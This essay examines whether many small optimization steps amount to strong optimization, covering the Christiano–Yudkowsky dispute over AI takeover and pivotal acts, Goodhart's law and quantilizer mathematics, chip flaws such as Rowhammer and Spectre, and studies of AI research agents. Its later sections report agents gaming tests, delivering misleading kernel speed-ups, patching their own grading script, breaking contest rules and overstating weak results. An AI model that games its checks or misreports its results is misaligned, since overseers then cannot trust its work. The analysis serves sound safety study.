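In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and could do so abruptly. He also agreed that there is probably no practical reward that people would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximize as hard as it could. He said he stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them.

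His main objection was that weak systems would not have to make one great leap. He expected early powerful AI to learn smaller tasks with short feedback loops, and people to combine these abilities in large projects. Humans would do much of the work at first and less over time. For the suspension bridge, one system might compare cable materials while another simulated wind loads and a third checked the simulation for mistakes. Engineers would then decide what to build. Each system would do a kind of task it had practised many times, as AI agents have since begun to do in software engineering.

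He also did not expect a sudden change from safe training to dangerous use. He expected developers to keep training their systems as the systems gradually became more capable, and weaker versions to reveal some of the problems of stronger ones. He argued that AI would be able to suggest research ideas and find flaws in them well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could double that pace, it could also greatly speed up research on making AI safe. He acknowledged that this would not solve the problem by itself, because AI would also be speeding up the development of dangerous systems.

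Christiano also called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that safe AI systems could help with safety research, produce convincing demonstrations of the danger, and use up opportunities that a dangerous AI would otherwise exploit to grow. Together these could greatly reduce the risk, even if none of them was decisive. He added that an AI company strong enough to shut down all its rivals could also dictate terms to governments, which would see it as a threat to their existence.

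If no single act has to be decisive, Yudkowsky's argument against weak acts is much weaker. He could still be right that the combined effort would come too late, since one careless project might be enough to cause a disaster. This part of the dispute is largely about how quickly dangerous AI will follow useful AI and how governments will respond, and the history of manufacturing offers little evidence about either.

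Extreme ultraviolet lithography does show that small tasks can add up to a large project, although its backers first had to make a long and unpopular bet. Arthur and Polak's program also depended on intermediate goals that people chose for it. Practising short tasks might not teach an AI to choose such goals well, because it can take years to find out whether a choice was right. In the projects that Christiano describes, humans could make these choices at first, but he expects the work to become increasingly automated.

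Yudkowsky also argued that humans could not verify any AI plan powerful enough to be pivotal. Christiano replied that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field of research and development. Engineers' experience is more mixed. Testing an adder takes moments, but chip plants with noisy yields needed thousands of wafers to confirm a small gain, and Liberty shipbuilders learned how serious the cracks were only after the ships had left the yard.

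## Whether many mild selections add up to a strong one, 2008–2026

Christiano's plan replaces one large step with many small tasks that people can check. Each task may involve only a modest choice between designs, but whether the whole project involves only modest optimization depends on how those choices add up. Yudkowsky proposed a way to add up the strength of many choices in 2008, the year of his blog debate with Hanson.

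### Measuring selection in bits

Yudkowsky's post *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from all the outcomes that could have happened and the optimizer's order of preference among them. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, and divide by the total number. The result, p, is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. The optimization power in bits is

log2(1/p)

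Picking the better of two options counts as one bit of selection, picking the best of 1,024 counts as ten, and reaching a one-in-a-million outcome counts as about 20. When two choices are independent, the probability of doing as well on both by chance is the product of the separate probabilities, so their bits add.

Suppose a shelf bracket has 20 independent parts, each available in two versions, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible brackets. An engineer who can test each part separately needs only 40 tests, two per part. Keeping the better version of each part produces the best of these brackets, the same one a computer would find by testing them all. Each choice contributes one bit of selection, for a total of 20 bits.

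A series of mild choices can produce an extreme result. If an AI improves a bracket 300 times, each time taking the best of ten drawings, each choice provides about 3.3 bits of selection, and the series provides about 1,000. Picking at random from the same drawings would produce the same series of choices about once in 10^300 attempts.

Testing one part at a time takes so few tests only if the parts are independent. If the best version of each part depends on the versions of several others, this method can miss the best bracket, and the number of tests needed to find it grows quickly, as it does with large clusters in the search models.

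The total also depends on the baseline. If competent engineers would have picked the better version of each part 90% of the time, each choice is worth only 0.15 bits relative to them. They would have made all 20 choices correctly about 12% of the time, so the finished bracket is worth three bits instead of 20. Yudkowsky makes the related point that a solution people find obvious seems to them to need little optimization, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find it. An AI that mostly does what good engineers would have done is therefore a much milder optimizer, by their standard, than the size of the design space suggests. The 300 choices from ten drawings differ because ordinary engineers would not have picked the top-scoring drawing every time.

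Bits do not measure effort or damage. Readers of the post objected that the measure ignores how many trials the optimizer needed. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads. It can achieve at most about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a structure around the Sun to power its search for proof that the coin is gone. A high bit count means that the final choice was unusual, which is dangerous only if the unusual options are bad.

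### A score that is half error

That depends on how the engineer scores the options. Suppose that the score is a flawed proxy:

score = true value + error

For each version of each part, the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. The higher of two draws from a normal distribution averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version scores about 0.8 on average. True value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that, about 0.4.

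After 20 choices, the score has risen by about 16, of which 8 is real improvement and 8 is error. The bracket gets better even though the engineer picks the worse version one time in four. With a perfect measure, it would have improved by about 11.3, so the flawed measure achieves 71% of that.

The ratio of real gain to error is the same after 20 choices as after one, but the total error is 20 times larger. If the error is only an overestimate, the buyer gets a good bracket, but not as good as advertised. An error of 8 is more serious if it is a loss of some kind of strength in the bracket.

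Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the error to depend on the true value. For normal distributions and strong selection, they find that the real share of the gain in the score approaches

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance between them, which is negative if options with large errors tend to have low true values. In the bracket example, a and b are both 1 and c is 0, which gives one half.

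They state the result for a true value that varies more than the error, which ensures the share is positive. Without that condition, the share can be negative. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the share is −0.25. The same 20 choices again raise the score by about 16 but lower the true value by about 4. This could happen if the easiest way to raise the score were to give up something the simulation leaves out.

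Even in the favourable case, the correlation between score and true value weakens as selection gets stronger. Among brackets that all score extremely well, a slightly higher score is hardly any evidence of a better bracket. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" because the average true value keeps rising. A weak correlation among the best designs therefore does not by itself show that further optimization does harm.

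### Shared, extreme and unfamiliar errors

The calculation with 20 parts treats all errors alike, but it matters whether they affect the same property. Suppose the bracket starts with 5 units of sideways strength to spare and each error removes 0.4. After 13 choices, it has no spare strength left. If the same total error of 8 were instead spread across 20 different properties, each with 5 units to spare, the bracket would lose about 0.4 of each and probably be fine.

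Shared errors are also harder to remove. If the error is random measurement noise, averaging four tests of each version cuts its variance to a quarter and raises the share of the measured gain that is real from 50% to 80%. But if a simulation omits a sideways load, running it four times leaves the resulting error unchanged.

Errors can also have a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a bug in the simulation adds 100 points to one option in every thousand. An engineer choosing between two versions of each of 20 parts looks at 40 options, so the chance of seeing an affected one is about 4%. A computer that generates a million complete designs and picks the one with the highest score will find about a thousand affected designs and almost certainly choose one of them. The mild choices are safer in this case because they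 expose the engineer to fewer options, but this protection shrinks as the choices continue. After 10,000 choices, the engineer will have seen about 20 affected options and chosen nearly all of them.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They consider an agent that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold, which they suggest as a model of a system that accepts any adequate action. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is light enough, raising the threshold raises the average true value without limit, provided that the true value has no upper limit. If the error's tail is much heavier than that of the true value, the average eventually returns to where it started, because nearly all very high scores come from huge errors. In that case, accepting any option above the threshold doesn't help if the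 threshold is very high.

They also examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The scores looked mostly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But the researchers think the errors are probably not independent of true quality, and that future reward models could have heavier tails.

Optimization is useless if the true value returns to its starting average, and harmful if the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi work through one such harmful case, in which the true value falls towards its minimum as the required score rises. With their tail parameter set to 3, doubling an already high required score cuts the average true value to about a quarter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which the expected true value falls without limit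 even though the error averages zero at every level of the true value.

Testing a proxy on ordinary designs gives an engineer little information about which kind of error it will make on extreme ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization pushes an AI towards kinds of output that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score. A series of mild choices can have the same effect. If each choice makes the bracket 2% thinner, 35 of them halve its thickness, and the simulation may never have been checked against a real bracket that thin.

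### Small steps towards a bad maximum

Even an accurate measure can mislead if it covers only some of what people want. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which every feature of a design is good but uses up limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximizing a proxy that leaves out some features drives those features to their lowest possible values. As long as an unmeasured feature is above its minimum, an optimizer can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a measured one.

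Neth gives an example in which a design has two features, x and y, and its true value is x + y. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20, neither feature can go below zero, and the proxy measures only x. Suppose engineers start with both at 3, for a true value of 6, and raise x in small steps. At first they have resources to spare, so they can raise x to about 3.6 without changing y, which brings the true value to almost 6.6. After that, they have to reduce y to raise x further. When x reaches 4, y has dropped to 2, and the true value is back to 6. When x reaches its maximum, y is zero and the true value is only about 4.25.

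The theorem applies to any sequence of changes that converges on the proxy's maximum, whatever the size of the steps. Engineers avoid the loss by stopping early, at an x of about 3.6, rather than by moving slowly.

Neth also argues that proxy optimization is not always harmful in the model. If both features start at 2, the true value starts at 4 and still ends at 4.25, so maximizing the proxy helps slightly. The outcome depends on the starting value and how far the unmeasured features can fall.

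Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such a reversal happens in small simulated worlds. They gave agents randomly generated proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agents pursued the proxy harder. The reversal was neither rare nor inevitable in these simulations, but the figure is not an estimate for real products, because engineers do not choose proxies at random.

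They explain this geometrically, representing an agent's possible behaviours as points in a solid with flat faces. The agent moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which at first usually raises the true reward as well. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further face. They use this to derive a rule for stopping before the true reward can fall, but the rule needs an upper limit on how far the proxy's direction can differ from the true one.

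*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that optimization should be limited because developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports part of that case with what it calls Goldilocks' Law. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, while a less capable agent can improve on the present with a much simpler proxy. The result shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so engineers would still have to find it and decide how much capability to allow.

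### Quantilizers and what their bound covers

Taylor's quantilizer avoids the need to know where a proxy breaks down. By picking at random from the top fraction q of what an ordinary process might produce, such as a team of engineers' drawings, it makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If D(a) is the ordinary probability of action a and h(a) is its hidden harm, then

expected harm ≤ sum of (D(a)/q)·h(a) = (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

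MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the factor as 10 for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% and 100 for one that picks from the top 1%. If one in a million of the engineers' drawings has a hidden fatal weakness, at most one in 100,000 of the top 10% does, even if that weakness raises a drawing's score. An optimizer that always takes the highest score has no such limit, because the drawing it picks could be the weak one.

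According to *When to use quantilization*, no other method gives a better worst-case limit on expected harm for the same score. If a method makes one action much more likely than the ordinary process does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. But the limit depends on how safe the ordinary process is. If the engineers' own drawings often lead to deaths, a limit of ten times their expected harm offers little reassurance.

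#### Twenty choices

The bound applies to one choice. If a 0.1-quantilizer designs the bracket's 20 parts one after another, each choice can make a given option ten times as likely, so a given combination of 20 options can become 10^20 times as likely.

For a worst case, suppose engineers draw a thin version of each part one time in ten, and the bracket collapses only if all 20 parts are thin. Ordinary engineers would produce such a bracket once in 10^20 attempts. If the score favours thin parts, the top tenth of drawings for each part are the thin ones. Every bracket the quantilizer produces then collapses, even though each choice stays within the limit of ten.

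The result is very different if the harm from each part doesn't depend on the other parts. If the engineers' expected harm from each part is h, their total across 20 parts is 20h. The quantilizer multiplies the expected harm from each part by at most ten, so its total is at most 200h. This limit grows in proportion to the number of parts, but the quantilizer's expected harm remains at most ten times the engineers'.

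Most real designs fall between these extremes. If each possible harm depends on two parts, the factor is 10^2, and if it depends on three, the factor is 10^3. The safety of a long series of mild choices therefore depends more on how many of them must combine to cause a disaster than on how many there are.

One remedy is to have the quantilizer pick a complete bracket from the top tenth of those engineers might draw, so the factor would be ten even for harms that involve every part. But this gives up much of the benefit. With the earlier normal distributions for true value and error, choosing each of 20 parts from the top tenth gains about 25 units of true value, while choosing a whole bracket from the top tenth gains about 5.5, because good and bad parts mostly cancel out within an ordinary bracket. The gain grows in proportion to the number of parts, n, when parts are chosen separately,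 but only in proportion to √n when complete designs are chosen.

#### Repeated use

MIRI notes that Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One approach in later theoretical work on systems that act many times limits how much more often a system may enter any situation, over its whole run, than the ordinary process would. If no situation becomes more than ten times as common and each visit does separate harm, the total expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary total, however long the run. Harm that builds up over many steps is harder to include, because a bracket with 19 thin parts must then count as a different situation from one with none. Limiting how often each such history occurs loses the benefit again.

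*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three simulated tasks, treating each complete way of playing as one choice. The quantilizers learned from the higher-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized this score leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than one that imitated them all.

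The quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents in all three tasks, but in the other two they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task covered by the theory's guarantee. Carey's programs only approximated true quantilizers because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations. The bound also assumes that whatever the score leaves out cannot be enormously good. If ordinary behaviour brings rare but huge benefits that nobody has measured, a quantilizer may lose them, and only imitation still has a guarantee.

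### Two flaws in dense, fast chips

Chip engineers have encountered both kinds of hidden harm. One built up as they shrank components, and the other came from combining features that were harmless on their own.

Memory chips store each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors leak, so the chip refreshes them many times a second. To read a bit, the chip opens the whole row that contains it, which slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. The disturbance did little harm while the capacitors were large and far apart, but manufacturers then packed them more closely and stored less charge in each. Eventually, a program could open one row so many times between refreshes that bits in the next row changed.

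Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel described the problem, now called Rowhammer, in 2014. They caused errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The following year, researchers at Google used such errors to take control of a computer. Ordinary programs rarely open one row so often, so a manufacturer could test a chip with normal software for years without finding the problem.

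Refreshing the memory more often helps, but it uses energy and keeps the memory busy. Manufacturers also added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours. Researchers got past these defences in DDR4 memory in 2020 and in some newer DDR5 modules in 2025. A 2024 revision of the DDR5 standard provides for counting how often each row opens, which should work better but doesn't protect memory that people already own.

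The other flaw comes from speculative execution. While a processor waits for data from slow memory, it guesses which instructions it will need next and starts on them. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. But the abandoned work can leave data in the cache, a small fast memory, and another program can work out what that data was by timing the cache's responses. In January 2018 several research teams disclosed attacks of this kind, called Meltdown and Spectre, that could read passwords and other secrets. Processors had used speculative execution since the 1990s.

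Software fixes slowed many programs by a few percent and some by much more, especially those that constantly call the operating system. Newer processors block Meltdown in hardware. Researchers keep finding new variants of Spectre, and designers cannot prevent them all without giving up much of the speed that speculation provides.

Guessing ahead, sharing a cache and letting programs measure time precisely are each useful and reasonable, but the leak needs all three. It resembles the bracket that collapses only when all its parts are thin, while Rowhammer is more like the bracket that loses a little sideways strength at every step. The measurement of density or speed was accurate in both cases, unlike the process names that stopped describing a chip's dimensions, but it didn't include security.

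These cases do not prove that mild choices are especially risky. Speculative execution was a deliberate, major change in how processors work, and a single bold design can contain an unnoticed flaw just as easily. The damage was also small compared with the benefits. Even after the repairs, computers are far faster and hold far more memory than if engineers had refused every change whose side effects they could not foresee.

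### Testing and repair

Engineers could reply that they do not rely on the score alone, because they also build the product, test it and fix what breaks. In the bracket example, each choice loses about 0.4 units of sideways strength, and the engineer has 5 to spare. If the engineer pushes a real bracket sideways after every five choices, the second test will show that only about one spare unit remains, and the engineer can put some metal back. The Liberty shipbuilders made repairs of this kind, though only after ships had fractured in service.

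This reply is strong when the tests measure what matters, because errors then add up only between one test and the next, not over the whole series of choices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that people need to validate a proxy under the selection it will guide, and adds that stronger optimization does not always make things worse. So engineers should test the designs the score has picked out, not a sample of ordinary ones.

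The reply fails if nobody thinks of the right test. Testing a thousand brackets with a load from above does not show whether they can withstand a push from the side. Finding a fault also helps little after millions of people have bought the product. Spectre already affected most of the world's computers when researchers disclosed it, and manufacturers could not replace all those processors.

A test can also become another proxy. Suppose a test catches a fault 90% of the time, and engineers respond to each failure with a superficial change and try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a faulty design passes at least once in 20 attempts is 88%. The engineers may believe they have repaired it. AI research agents have also learned to pass tests without doing the intended work.

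Some failures leave no chance for repair, as Yudkowsky argued about an AI's first large task. Christiano answered that weaker systems would reveal many of the problems first. That is true of faults that grow gradually, like the lost sideways strength, but not of a fault that appears only when the last of 20 thin parts is in place.

The speed at which design choices are made also matters. If a real test takes a month and human engineers make five choices in that time, the bracket loses about 2 units of sideways strength between tests. With an AI making 300 choices in the same month, the bracket would lose about 120 units, if it had that much to lose. If the bracket had 5 units to spare, the AI would have to wait for a test after every 12 choices.

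## AI agents doing incremental engineering, 2020–2026

An AI that makes hundreds of design choices a month needs to test them quickly. So far, AI systems have done most of their engineering on problems where a test takes minutes or hours and produces a single number. Chip layout was one of the first such problems.

### Google's chips and data centres

Processor designers have to decide where on the die to put the large blocks, most of them memory, before software places millions of small logic cells around them. Placing the large blocks could take engineers weeks or months. In 2020 Google researchers described a system that learned to do this by reinforcement learning, trying many layouts and adjusting to a numerical reward. In Nature the following year, they claimed that it matched or beat the engineers' layouts in less than six hours, and Google used it to design its own AI processors.

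Calculating how well a finished layout would perform takes hours, too long for a system that learns from thousands of attempts. The reward was therefore a quick estimate based on wire length and how crowded the layout was.

Other researchers disputed the results. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the system as well as it could from the code Google had released. In the group's tests, a commercial design program and simulated annealing, a decades-old method of trial and error, usually did better. The group also found that the quick estimate did not reliably predict the quality of the finished layout. Google's researchers replied that the group had used much less computing power and had not first trained the system on earlier chips, as their method required. The group could not have repeated that training exactly, because Google had not released those chip designs.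 Nature investigated the article, did not retract it, and published an addendum in 2024.

Google has kept using the system, so its engineers presumably find it useful. But its continued use doesn't show that it beats older methods given the same time and computers, and outsiders lack the data to check.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on programs instead of layouts. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the versions that score well. Google reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google processor, and the chip's designers checked the change before accepting it.

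AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel, a small program that performs a heavy calculation on an AI chip, by 23%. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of it. These are Google's own figures, and nobody outside the company can check how well its data centres run, though mathematicians can check AlphaEvolve's proofs and constructions.

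### Karpathy's 700 experiments

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, showed that such a search needs only a simple setup. He maintains nanochat, a project for training small language models cheaply. His program, autoresearch, gives an AI agent one file of about 630 lines of training code. The agent changes the code, trains a small model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the result improves, the agent keeps the change and continues from there. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes worth keeping.

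Karpathy then applied the changes to a model twice as deep. He reports the result in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks how long a machine with eight graphics processors takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combination of 22 tests. The changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. If all 20 contributed equally, each saved about 0.6%.

A few days earlier, Karpathy had made a larger gain on the same leaderboard, cutting the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mostly by switching to a different collection of training text. He had tried several other collections without success before a contributor found this one.

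The agent's changes might not have worked on the larger model. In February, Karpathy had found that one of nanochat's settings, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment, suited a 12-layer model but was too small for a 26-layer one. The agent experimented on a 12-layer model, so it could easily have found other settings that suited only the smaller size. A single training run could also beat GPT-2 by luck. When Karpathy trained the previous record-holder seven times with the same code, three of the models fell short of GPT-2. For the new record he trained five models, and their average cleared the threshold by a much wider margin.

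Critics complained that autoresearch had merely rediscovered hyperparameter tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate, which older software can do without a language model. In the Hacker News discussion *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), Karpathy conceded that the agent seemed to default to something like this without more specific instructions. For a second round, he told it to look for ideas in a related project. It did more tuning but also produced new code for the model's structure, some of which helped, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours. The agent chose, adapted and tested ideas that people had already published.

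The method also works outside AI. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of it on Liquid, a program for generating web pages that he first wrote in 2005. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Lütke found dozens of small optimizations that together made Liquid 53% faster. Liquid had been in use for two decades, so even mature software can have room for many small improvements that nobody had thought worth an engineer's time.

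### The NanoGPT speedrun

Karpathy's agent borrowed from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Anyone can read the code behind each record, so researchers can compare agents with people on the same task.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the code for one speedrun record and measured how much of the next speed-up they could find. Without hints, they recovered no more than 20% of the speed-up people had achieved. Pseudocode describing the improvement helped most, but the agents still fell well short of the human result. Each agent had only 20 attempts, and the models behind them are now well over a year old.

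Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. On average, each record made training about 4.6% faster. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, classified every record by how hard its idea was to find. It rated lowering a limit on the model's output values from 30 to 15 as shallow, and increasing the amount of text per adjustment in three stages as moderate, because that takes some expertise. Shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21-fold of the speed-up. Because the gains multiply, deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

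One of the deeper ideas was Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's weights. Developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2, later adopted it, so its value outside the contest was far greater than its share of the 31-fold total.

An easy step can also rest on someone else's hard work. One record gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, newly released software for an important part of the calculation. METR counts the step as shallow because the contributor did little more than adopt the software, although the software itself is sophisticated. Enos had the same difficulty with advances that oil refiners borrowed from other industries. By METR's count, techniques taken directly from elsewhere account for 6.7-fold of the speed-up, adapted techniques for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6-fold, though invented ideas became more common in the later records.

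Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rates none of them as deep. One agent did find a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled program silently ignored a setting. METR warns against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, because a random handful of recent human records would look much the same. It also notes that the record omits failed attempts, that nobody has disclosed how much computing the agents used or how closely people directed them, and that the models' training data may have included useful ideas.

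#### Ten thousand runs

Prime Intellect, which develops tools for autonomous research, reported an experiment with two commercial coding agents in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and they made about 10,000 runs. Their best result took 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

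In one session, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. The agents proposed many, but none improved on the baseline. They made progress when they could combine and tune methods from the public leaderboard, and they fell behind when they stopped checking it for new human ideas. People intervened about 100 times, often just to check on an agent, but sometimes because it had broken the rules or become stuck on one method.

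The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had them remove components one at a time and retune some settings, one record improved by about 20 steps, because some of the additions had been making the result worse. A search that keeps whatever raises the score can accumulate parts that helped only in combination with something it later changed, or that never helped and were kept by chance.

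With this many runs, the best score can owe a lot to luck. If 10,000 equally good versions of a program have normally distributed random scores, the best score will be nearly four standard deviations above the average, compared with about 1.9 for 20 versions. The contest therefore requires results to pass a statistical test, which prevents entrants from trying many random starting points and submitting the luckiest.

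### The gains that small experiments miss

The speedrun suggests that most progress in training comes from modest ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the period from 2012 to 2023. An earlier study had estimated that, over those years, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to the same performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and his co-authors trained small models with and without the best-known improvements to see where the gain came from.

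Most improvements made less than a twofold difference on their own. Multiplying the separate gains gives a combined factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was only 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the expected gain disappeared because the improvements overlapped, which simple multiplication ignores.

They then trained models of different sizes and found one change whose benefit grew with scale. It was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word after another, to the transformer. At one level of accuracy, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation, and at a higher level, 29 times less. Extrapolating to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023 gives a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing computation between the size of the model and the amount of training text adds another 3.7, and everything else only 2.6:

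352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

In logarithmic terms, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total. But the largest models in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters, so the 350-fold figure depends on a trend holding over several further orders of magnitude of computation. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale transformers. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the total, and the difference could include many small improvements that nobody tested.

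The two findings are compatible. The speedrun began in 2024 with a transformer, so the largest step in Gundlach's account had already happened, much as the later savings in oil refining began after the first plant was built. The speedrun also keeps model size fixed, which hides any benefit that grows with scale. And it rewards using the hardware more efficiently, which Gundlach's measure leaves out.

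An idea like the transformer may look unremarkable in a five-minute test on a small model, and an idea that pays off only in large models may even make a small one worse. Gundlach and colleagues expect such ideas to be hard to recognize without a lot of computing power. An agent that experimented on small models and kept only what improved them would discard these ideas.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

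Most of these agents improve a product without changing their own program. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of search to the agent itself. They all work for Weco AI, which sells research agents, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

The AIDE² system changes only the code around its language model, which controls what the agent tries next, what it remembers and which answer it submits. An outer agent proposes a rewrite of this code, and the rewritten agent then works on a set of engineering tasks with a fixed budget. The rewritten agent is given one score while it works, and the outer agent is given another, calculated from hidden data. AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if the hidden score beats the best so far.

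In eight days, AIDE² produced 100 versions, including the original, and accepted seven rewrites. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

The seven rewrites contain sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one switches between five strategies and occasionally tries a different one to avoid getting stuck. It also replaces the full history of its work with a short summary, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the task. An experienced developer could have thought of either change. Another addition was meant to avoid picking solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it, they found that it had never changed a choice.

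Because the grades are noisy, the best of 100 probably overstates the agent's ability. Tasks that played no part in the selection are a stronger test. On four outside benchmarks, including one about weather forecasting, the final version matched or beat Weco's human-designed agent. An earlier version beat the final one on two of the four, so later rewrites did not help everywhere. Srikanth and colleagues also had an improved agent propose the rewrites. It did about as well as the human-designed agent, but there were too few runs to tell them apart.

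#### Less reward hacking

The researchers also measured reward hacking, which the search had not tried to reduce. They asked the agents to speed up kernels, showing them only how fast each kernel ran by itself, and then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the gain survived. The original agent's kernels failed this check in 55% of cases, the final agent's in 32%, and those of Weco's human-designed agent in 39%.

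This is encouraging, because selecting for high scores could have produced agents that chase scores. But there were only 38 cases. Failures fell from 21 to 12, so the final agent still delivered a misleading gain nearly a third of the time, and its lead over the human-designed agent was three cases. The researchers do not know which rewrite caused the drop. A failure does not necessarily involve cheating, because a kernel can be legitimately fast by itself but slow inside a larger program.

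One of the rewrites changed the scoring. A grading script for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, wiping out the results of all the others, and the agent added a small patch to prevent this. The repair was legitimate, and the researchers note that the agent fixed the flaw instead of exploiting it. But some of the rise in the grade may have come from the repair rather than from better research. An agent that can patch its own grading could also do so to inflate its score.

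### Engineering without research

Anthropic gives its models a test in which they speed up the code that trains a small language model. By the company's own figures, the speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the starting code wastes almost all of its running time. Karpathy's agent improved nanochat, which people had already tuned, by 11%.

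All of these tasks come with a measure of success, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that does not. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, a $3,000 budget for model use, and separate computing power to find an answer and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

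The agents did all of the engineering without help. The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents first proposed directions close to the authors' own, but tested these on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

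The agents could have known the work was poor. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and their own review process never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. In a repeat of one experiment, an OpenAI model with different software failed in similar ways. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the result describes the agents of mid-2026 and may not hold for later ones.

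In these studies, the agents succeed at finding better settings, combining published techniques, noticing bugs and removing waste, and they do more of this work than any engineer would have the patience for. Much of the improvement in oil refining and chipmaking between inventions came from this kind of work. Their successes don't include the invention of Muon or the decision to replace one design with another that looks no better in a small test. Kirgis and colleagues identify a less obvious gap in the agents' ability to recognize when a line of work has failed and start again. Hollander's competent engineers presumably had that judgment, so "minor" technical change may require more than the agents in this test could do.

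### Are thousands of scored trials still mild?

Karpathy's loop was a strong optimizer by Yudkowsky's measure. About one experiment in 35 produced a change worth keeping, so each kept change represents roughly five bits of selection. If the changes are independent, 20 of them represent about 100 bits, whereas picking the best of 700 complete programs would have provided fewer than ten.

The figure is much lower if the baseline is ordinary tuning software, which a critic on Hacker News claimed would have found most of the same changes faster. If the critic is right, the agent's result is hardly unusual by the standard of what engineers already do, however many trials it took. The changes were also few enough for a person to read, and they made a small model train 11% faster.

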